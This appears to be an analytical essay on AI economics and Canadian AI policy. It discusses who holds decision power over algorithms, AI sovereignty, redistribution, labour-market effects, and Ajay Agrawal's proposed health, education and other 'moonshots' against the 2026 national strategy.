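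A system solution can move a great deal of power from some people to others even though the machine makes no decisions. Goldfarb gave an example in the Technology Policy Institute's *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*, an October 2022 podcast interview. News reports had described Amazon as automatically firing warehouse workers whose productivity scores were too low. Goldfarb said the reports were largely wrong, but that even if they had been right, a person would have made the decision. Somebody at headquarters who distrusted the warehouse managers would have built a tool to measure performance and chosen the score at which people lost their jobs. That person would have taken power from the managers and used it on a massive scale.

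People who already have power can also resist such a redesign. Goldfarb noted that AI had replaced many of the people who once typed up radiologists' dictation, but few radiologists. He gave technical and regulatory reasons for the difference, and added that radiologists decide how their departments work and people tend not to eliminate their own jobs.

Goldfarb's more hopeful example was Flint, Michigan, where two professors built an algorithm to predict which houses had lead water pipes. When the city followed it, about 80% of the pipes crews dug up contained lead. Residents whose pipes stayed in the ground complained that this was unfair, and politicians switched to digging street by street, apparently starting with areas that had voted for them. The share fell to about 20%. After residents went to court, a judge ordered the city to use the algorithm again, and the share rose to 70%. He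 concluded that once a good prediction exists, bad decisions become hard to defend.

That worked in Flint partly because digging up a pipe shows whether it contains lead, whereas an employer that rejects a job applicant never learns how well that person would have done. Residents also reasonably wanted to know for certain about their own pipes. The algorithm could show how many fewer lead pipes crews would find under the politicians' plan, but not how much weight the residents' wish for certainty deserved.

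Goldfarb said that regulation should start by identifying the people responsible for a decision, and that lawmakers could then choose among incentives, criminal law and tort law. This is sensible but modest, because it would give a dismissed worker someone to sue but would not give workers or local managers any say in where headquarters set the threshold. Goldfarb also limited his argument to prediction tools and said that artificial general intelligence would need a different economics. AI agents now make long series of choices that nobody reviews. A company can still be responsible for using an agent, but its managers may not know what judgments the agent is making for them.

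### Judgment or ownership

In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) compared advanced AI to an island of millions of geniuses willing to work for modest wages. They warned that a few companies or countries with a monopoly on access to the geniuses could also monopolise wealth and power. But their main argument was that as machines take over prediction, wealth and power will increasingly go to people and places with good judgment.

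Their evidence for this was thin. They relied on two studies. In May 2025 MIT disowned one of them, about scientists using AI, saying it had no confidence in the data. The other found that AI helped the least experienced call-centre workers most, which fits their theory, but judgment matters little in that work.

Their recommendations were also mild compared with the warning. They suggested wider access to training in complex decisions, more international movement of talent, and public money to spread AI infrastructure and adoption beyond the places that already dominate. Some of these measures might create rivals to a monopolist over time, but none would restrain an existing one.

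Kasy focuses instead on ownership. An AI system maximises a measurable objective, such as the time people spend on a social network. The people who control data, computing power, expertise and energy, which he calls the means of prediction, choose that objective. Kasy thinks most controversies about AI arise because people disagree about the objective, and only rarely because the AI fails to achieve it. For example, software that screens out job applicants who seem likely to join a union may be working exactly as the employer intended.

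Kasy's account explains the Amazon story better. Headquarters could override the warehouse managers because it employed them and owned the data, whether or not its judgment was good. But ownership does not explain everything, since a hospital that rents a model can often set its own threshold for calling a patient back, and the developer may neither know nor care what it is. How much of the judgment stays with the hospital depends largely on whether it could switch suppliers. If it could not, the developer could dictate terms, including what the model may be used for. Competition therefore affects who makes decisions as well as the prices developers charge.

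Kasy also argues that giving people control over their own data will not solve the problem. Suppose a health insurer collects medical records under a system that hides whether any particular person took part. Sharing a record is then safe for each individual. But the insurer can still learn from the combined records which publicly visible traits predict a disease, and refuse to cover everyone who has them. People with those traits can't prevent this by withholding their own records.

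Kasy's answer is democratic control by the people whom the decisions affect. One method is to choose a representative group at random, as courts choose juries, and give its members time to study the issue before they decide. Another lets everyone vote on each question or pass their vote to somebody they trust. Kasy says little about how a panel's decision would bind a multinational company, or who would count as affected when a social network has users in a hundred countries. Panels would also slow AI adoption, a delay Agrawal wants to avoid. They seem most practical for public services. For example, a randomly chosen panel of patients could advise the kind of medical testing agency Agrawal wants on how bad various mistakes are.

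### AI sovereignty

In 2018 Agrawal and his co-authors treated national competition in AI mainly as a question of which countries would earn the profits. Agrawal has since become more concerned about control. He served on the Canadian government's AI Strategy Task Force, which advised on a new national strategy in late 2025. In his submission he mostly proposed ambitious public goals, but he also discussed AI sovereignty, a country's ability to keep control of the systems its essential services rely on.

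According to MPAC's *2026 AI Roundtable* (2026), the minutes of a meeting hosted by Ontario's property assessment agency, Agrawal argued that sovereignty does not require Canada to build everything at home. He said Canada should keep its options open and guarantee domestic access to critical inference (running trained models), so that essential services continue if a foreign provider fails. He also said it should gain bargaining power by becoming a leading producer of at least one indispensable component of AI systems. In *Canada Needs an AI ‘Moonshot’*, a 2026 magazine column, Agrawal said that sovereignty "does not mean isolation or protectionism". He wanted Canadians to keep meaningful control over data, infrastructure and decision-making systems, so that the judgment built into public services reflects Canadian values.

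Events soon tested the part about access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, October 2026). Geist (2026) noted that Canada's cyber defence agency had been using Anthropic's most advanced model before the withdrawal, and that Canada's AI minister had called this access essential to protecting Canadian institutions. Canada's close military and intelligence ties with the United States had not given it dependable access.

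The episode also shows that computing power is only part of assured access. A data centre in Ontario is of limited use in a dispute if the model it runs belongs to an American company that Washington can order to withdraw it. Canada would need a model it could legally keep running, whether Canadian or open, even if that model was less capable. Much of the government's 2026 strategy concerns hardware. According to a report by RBC, the Canadian bank, the government plans sovereign computing partnerships with 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030 and a public supercomputer by 2031. Policy Options (2026) warned that an expensive, underused computing cluster would be a "technology showcase". It proposed a more useful test: whether a hospital or tax agency could keep operating under stress.

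Bargaining power is harder to get. The Dutch company ASML has it because nobody else makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Another member of the task force, Ian Rae of the cloud company Aptum, suggested that Canada could refine rare earths for magnets and semiconductors, according to BetaKit's *We read every submission from Canada’s AI task force*. Such a product would give Canada leverage only if the buyer could not replace it before a dispute ended. Using that leverage might also provoke retaliation from a much larger trading partner.

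This conflicts somewhat with Agrawal's wish for fast adoption, because the quickest way to adopt AI is usually to buy the best foreign system. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible* lists inefficient investment, underperformance and reduced competitiveness among the risks of building domestic systems. Michael Geist's *AI Task Force Common Themes Synthesis* (2026) found the task force divided over the same choice, between backing national champions and spreading AI widely. Agrawal's version avoids the worst of the conflict because he asks for guaranteed access only where a service is essential.

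An organization can judge a backup like insurance. Suppose a hospital network would lose $10 million for each day without its AI, and there is a 5% chance each year of a 19-day interruption like the one in June 2026 (the loss and the probability are invented). The expected loss is $9.5 million a year, so a backup that prevented all of it would be worth buying for less than that. A city parks department that would lose a few thousand dollars a day should take the best product and accept the risk.

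But the kind of adoption that Agrawal most wants would make an interruption more harmful. A hospital that has added AI to one step can switch it off and return to the old method, but one that has redesigned its staffing, scheduling and training around AI may no longer have that option. Such a hospital would therefore need to arrange its backup before the redesign and practise running on it.

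## Jobs, redistribution and public goals for AI

A hospital that redesigns its work around AI may also need fewer people. In 2018, Agrawal and colleagues took up the economist Betsey Stevenson's questions of whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time if machines take their jobs, and whether society can find a stable and fair way to distribute income. They reported that nearly all economists were optimistic about jobs in the long run, but added that "the long run can be a very long time". They then surveyed the main policies for the meantime without committing to any of them.

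### Schooling, taxes and cash

On education, Agrawal and his co-authors stressed judgment, including the skill of turning an organisation's goals into something a machine can work on. David Deming's research pointed to social skills, since machines might leave people the work of motivating and comforting one another. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman doubted that people would keep even this work, because human reactions are fairly easy to predict and machines do not get grumpy or hungry. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that people might need to keep training throughout adulthood, since finishing one's education at 22 makes little sense if nobody knows which skills will last.

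They also saw a problem with simply sending more people to university. Graduates may gain most from AI because of abilities they would have had without a degree, in which case a degree would help everyone else much less. And many future jobs may be in the sectors AI improves least, because sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. The Public Policy Forum's *Six key takeaways from Canada’s AI strategy* makes a similar case for paying to retrain displaced workers for child care, elder care, the skilled trades and other fields short of workers.

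Taxing capital is more contentious. Bill Gates proposed a tax on robots, but in standard models such a tax makes society poorer because firms invest less and productivity grows more slowly. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz found two conditions under which a government could redistribute income without doing much of this damage.

The first is that production depends on something in fixed supply, such as a raw material. As machines become abundant, the owners of the scarce input can charge more for it. Because the supply is fixed, a government can tax that income without reducing the supply.

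The second condition is that the supply of capital responds little to its return, which economists call a low elasticity. If a tax cuts the return on capital by 10%, the amount of capital falls by about 1% with an elasticity of 0.1, but by about 20% with an elasticity of 2. When the elasticity is low enough, a government can combine capital taxes with changes to intellectual property rights, such as shorter patents, which let competitors sell cheap copies sooner.

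A single country would struggle to meet the second condition, because a company can build its next data centre elsewhere. The first is more promising, since land and mineral deposits cannot move, but it may not capture much of the income from AI. Agrawal told the Technology Policy Institute in 2024 that he expected electricity to become the main constraint on AI once chips were plentiful. Unlike land, electricity is not in fixed supply, because utilities can build more power stations.

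The 2018 paper also reported objections to a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Jason Furman argued that it would probably increase inequality, because existing transfers go mostly to the poorer half of the population. If a government divides $10,000 among the poorest five of ten people, each gets $2,000. If it divides the same money among all ten, each gets $1,000, so the poorest five lose half their support. Austan Goolsbee added that a basic income might lead low-paid people to work less. He also thought it unrealistic to replace the safety net with cash, because rich societies will not turn a dying person away from a hospital, even one who has gambled the money away.

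These are good arguments against replacing existing programmes with a basic income, but weaker ones against adding one to them and funding it with taxes on the rich, which would reduce inequality. Goolsbee's concern about work would also matter much less if machines did most of the work. Agrawal and his co-authors did not pursue either possibility. They noted that governments could instead strengthen the existing safety net through larger transfers, more health spending or more progressive taxes, and that the costs and benefits of these measures were well known and had little to do with AI.

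### Will AI narrow pay gaps?

In 2018, Agrawal and his co-authors gave two reasons to expect AI to increase inequality. Educated workers might learn to use AI more easily, as they had with computers, and income might shift from workers to the owners of capital. They also reproduced a 2016 White House estimate that the median probability of automation was 83% for jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31% for jobs paying $20 to $40, and 4% for jobs paying more than $40.

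They also considered the opposite possibility. Prediction, such as medical diagnosis, is a core task in many well-paid jobs, so cheap prediction might reduce the premium that doctors and financial analysts earn. But they thought this unlikely, because skilled workers such as accountants had adapted to computers more easily than factory workers had adapted to automation.

By 2024 Agrawal was describing narrower pay gaps as a serious possibility. He told the Technology Policy Institute that experts on technology and work fell into three camps. The first expected AI to resemble the mechanisation of farming, which cut agriculture's share of workers from more than half to less than 2% without causing mass unemployment. The second thought AI would narrow pay gaps because it helped the least skilled people in a job the most. The third expected machines to do nearly all the work. Agrawal attributed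 the second view to others, but he presented it sympathetically and explained it with his own taxi example. In 2025, he and his co-authors again expected wealth to go to people with good judgment, which would widen gaps unless good judgment were common.

The evidence from 2025 does not show AI narrowing wage gaps across the economy, even though AI helped novices most in the call-centre study that Agrawal and his co-authors cited. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) compared Danish survey answers about chatbots with administrative records and found essentially no effect on earnings or hours through 2024, ruling out average effects larger than about 1%. The workers used chatbots, which are much less capable than the agents of 2026.

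Studies of people who already have a job also miss those whom employers never hire. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in those occupations saw no similar fall, and pay changed little. So AI could help novices catch up with their colleagues while making entry-level jobs harder to get. Agrawal was nevertheless very hopeful about young people when he spoke to The Peak in 2026. He expected them to find more creative uses for AI than people with established careers, and compared the opportunity to the opening of the American West.

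The middle camp's argument covers only the pay gap between workers, and narrowing that gap would not necessarily reduce inequality overall. In a hypothetical economy, one worker earns $40, another earns $80 and the firm's owner earns $80. AI then raises total income from $200 to $300, with the workers getting $45 and $60 and the owner getting $195. The better-paid worker now earns a third more than the other, down from twice as much, but the workers' combined share of income has fallen from 60% to 35%.

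### "Everyone's got a body"

In the 2024 interview, Agrawal said income would be hard to distribute if machines did almost all the work. He described work as a crude way of spreading wealth, because people work with their bodies and "everyone's got a body". Without that work, society would be richer but would need a new way to divide the wealth. He said most people did not find the various forms of basic income very satisfying, and called distribution "still an open question".

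He was less worried about whether people would find purpose without jobs. He had heard convincing arguments that schools teach people to get their sense of purpose from work, and that this tendency is not innate.

The argument about bodies is good, but owning a body provides income only while somebody will pay for what it can do. Wages could fall a long way before machines did every job, so governments might need another way to distribute income well before then. One option would be to give every citizen a share in the capital that replaced the work. Agrawal did not propose this or any other scheme in the interview.

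Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal returned to the problem in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), which lists income distribution and human well-being among nine "grand challenges" for economists. Treating distribution as a research problem is reasonable for an academic agenda, but it leaves open what a government should do in the meantime. By July 2026, when he helped organise the economists' statement on transformative AI, Agrawal wanted governments to act sooner. His own most detailed proposals, however, are about public services.

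### Five moonshots

In September 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, gave the 28 members of the AI Strategy Task Force a month to make proposals. The federal industry department's page *AI Strategy Task Force* lists Agrawal under the theme of scaling up Canadian companies and attracting investment. His memo went well beyond that theme. According to MPAC, whose AI roundtable discussed the memo, he argued that becoming the "best AI country in the world" is a meaningless target without measurable outcomes. He proposed five "moonshots", each of which would cut a delay or a failure rate by 90%.

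| Field | Measure | Now | Target | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | Median time from referral to definitive treatment | 120 days | 12 days | Several common types of care in at least two provinces |
| Education | Share of Grade 3 pupils who do not read proficiently | About 30% | 3% | Participating districts in at least two provinces or territories |
| Natural resources | Median time from detecting a wildfire or oil spill to containing it | 10 hours | 1 hour | At least two kinds of resource, in different regions |
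| Defence | Time to detect and classify an intrusion by air or sea | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | Defined approaches to Canada |
| Homelessness | Median time from first contact to stable housing | 300 days | 30 days | Toronto, Vancouver and Montreal |

In health care, AI would help read scans, send each referral to a clinic with free capacity and plan the use of operating rooms. In education, it would screen children from kindergarten onwards and help tutor those falling behind. For wildfires, it would predict which lightning strikes were likely to start a fire, so crews could move before the fire started.

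Agrawal uses the same 90% figure for five unrelated problems, which suggests that he chose it to force a redesign and did not derive it from what is feasible in each field. The housing target counts only people who keep their homes for 180 days, and the defence target limits false alarms, but MPAC lists no such safeguard for health care. The health care target is a median, so a province would meet it if just over half of patients got treatment within 12 days, even if the others waited for years. Agrawal described a broader goal to The Peak, a 90% cut in waiting times "across the board".

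Shortages that better prediction does not relieve can also limit what AI achieves. Software that matches homeless people with vacant flats faster will not house many people within 30 days if there are too few flats. Agrawal accepts that AI is only one part of each solution, but for homelessness the other parts may account for most of the cost.

In his 2026 column, Agrawal supported government leadership partly because shorter waits help society broadly without producing much profit for any one firm, whereas venture capital rewards companies that grow fast and keep competitors out. Rivals can also copy what a firm learns from its experiments. Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry*, quotes the memo's claim that "markets alone will under-invest in experimentation", partly for this reason and partly because companies worry about regulation.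 Agrawal wanted the government to invite proposals from businesses, charities and public bodies, choose among them solely on their likelihood of success, and publish the lessons.

He also argues that governments can coordinate agencies, provinces and industries in a way no company can. His example was Estonia, which barred its agencies from asking people for information the state already held. The agencies then had to build systems that shared data, and staff could spend their time on unusual cases. This is a good example of a rule forcing a system solution, but Estonia is small and has a single national government, while in Canada the provinces run most hospitals and schools.

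### Do ambitious goals protect jobs?

Agrawal argued in the column that moonshots would also help with jobs. If hospitals use AI to maintain today's long waits with fewer staff, many people may lose their jobs. If hospitals use it to cut waits by 90%, he expects them to need more skilled people.

Suppose a hospital department has 100 staff and AI doubles what each of them can do (all the figures in this example are invented). The number of staff it needs is

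100 × (new output ÷ old output) ÷ 2.

The department needs 50 people to treat the same number of patients as before, and 150 to treat three times as many. It has to treat at least twice as many patients for all 100 to keep their jobs.

But in the long run, a 90% shorter wait requires nothing close to double the output. Suppose doctors refer 100 patients a day to the department, which treats 100 a day, and the average wait is 120 days. Then 12,000 people are waiting. For the wait to be 12 days, the list must shrink to 1,200. Once AI allows the same staff to treat 200 patients a day, they can shorten the list by the necessary 10,800 in 108 days. After that, about half the staff can treat the 100 new patients who arrive each day.

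The department would need some spare capacity to keep the queue short in busy weeks. Shorter waits would also attract people who now go abroad for treatment or give up. But referrals would have to double to keep all 100 staff busy, so the health moonshot protects jobs only if there is a lot of unmet need and the government will pay to meet it. A government short of money could meet the target and then cut the staff.

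Agrawal gave another reason for optimism about jobs in a May 2025 speech, saying that re-engineering the economy around AI would take massive human effort, especially in roles involving judgment (Techcouver, 2025). That is probably true for some years, but some of the work is temporary, and the people who do it may not be the people whose jobs the redesign removes.

### Canada's choice of target

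*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the new government strategy that ISED published in June 2026, aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It also projects up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 and a gain of nearly $200 billion in GDP. Agrawal says a strategy should be judged by whether outcomes improve, regardless of how widely people use AI.

Agrawal has worried since 2018 that AI will spread too slowly, but an adoption target is an imperfect remedy. A shop that uses a chatbot to write product descriptions could count towards the 60% as much as a manufacturer that has redesigned its factory. The C.D. Howe Institute's *The Path from the Canada Investment Summit to a More Prosperous Canada* warns that the figures for adoption, jobs and growth could all rise while productivity and competitiveness disappoint.

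Build Canada, an advocacy group whose chair also served on the task force, goes further in *An AI strategy for users, not builders*. It argues that cutting health-care waits by 90% would produce Canadian companies and exportable knowledge, and that reaching 60% AI adoption would produce neither. That is too harsh on the adoption target, because some firms might discover how AI could help them by trying it. ISED reports that 78% of the firms not using AI do not see how it would benefit what they sell.

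The strategy does include something close to Agrawal's idea. A new AI Missions Program will fund projects with "clear, measurable targets", starting with $200 million for health. ISED lists better access to primary care, shorter emergency-room waits and less paperwork for doctors among the possible benefits, but its description of the mission gives no figure for any of them. The budget is also small for redesigning the health system. The Canadian Institute for Health Information put Canada's health spending at about $372 billion in 2024, so $200 million equals less than five hours of that spending. When The Peak asked how to get the government to accept a moonshot, Agrawal said he had proposed it and "the proof will be in the pudding".

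ISED's own example of success is CHARTWatch, a system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that monitors patients' data and warns staff hours before someone is likely to deteriorate. Unexpected deaths on the ward fell 26% after the hospital began using it. CHARTWatch is closer to a point solution than to a system solution, so a government that funded only complete redesigns might pass over tools like it.

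### Capacity and consent

Some participants in MPAC's roundtable doubted that a bureaucratic government could deliver system solutions, while others pointed to Canada's past national projects. Participants saw the difficulty of building coalitions as a major barrier, even where everyone agrees on the benefits, because health care and education have fragmented governance and competing priorities.

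The federal government has not yet shown that it has the staff for the job. ISED plans to recruit technical experts through a fellowship programme and to speed up AI purchasing through an Office of Digital Transformation. In the week of the launch, Build Canada's newsletter pointed readers to a *Toronto Star* article on that office and described the office as a campaign commitment that had yet to materialise. Marc Etienne Ouimette, another member of the task force, preferred a balanced strategy to any "single moonshot project", according to BetaKit. Agrawal proposed five moonshots, but trying them all at once would further strain the same limited group of officials.

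The moonshots also depend on data that people may not want governments to combine. Agrawal's column suggests using AI to identify children at risk of reading badly, and notes that schools, libraries and social services already collect extensive data. A parent who is happy for a teacher to see a reading score may object if the same system uses records of the family's contact with social workers. Homeless people are less able to object, because they may fear losing their place in the housing queue. MPAC's participants raised similar concerns about AI in mental health and family violence services.

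Canadians are wary of AI. ISED reports that 34% think it is good for society and 36% think it is harmful, and that Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. The government's consultation, which included Agrawal's memo, drew more than 11,000 submissions. *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy* (2025) objected to the 30-day timetable, asked for an extension to February 2026 and called for a more representative task force.

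Build Canada thinks moonshots could win people over by showing AI applied to problems they care about. That may be right for patients and parents. But in an Angus Reid poll that Build Canada cites, 79% of Canadians agreed that companies using AI to replace workers should pay higher taxes. Such a tax is close to a robot tax, which leaves society poorer in the standard models that Agrawal and his co-authors cited. None of the moonshots would replace a lost salary. In a submission to the same task force, Alex LaPlante of the Royal Bank of Canada came closer to answering that concern by proposing an "AI Transition Fund" to give displaced workers bursaries and tax credits.
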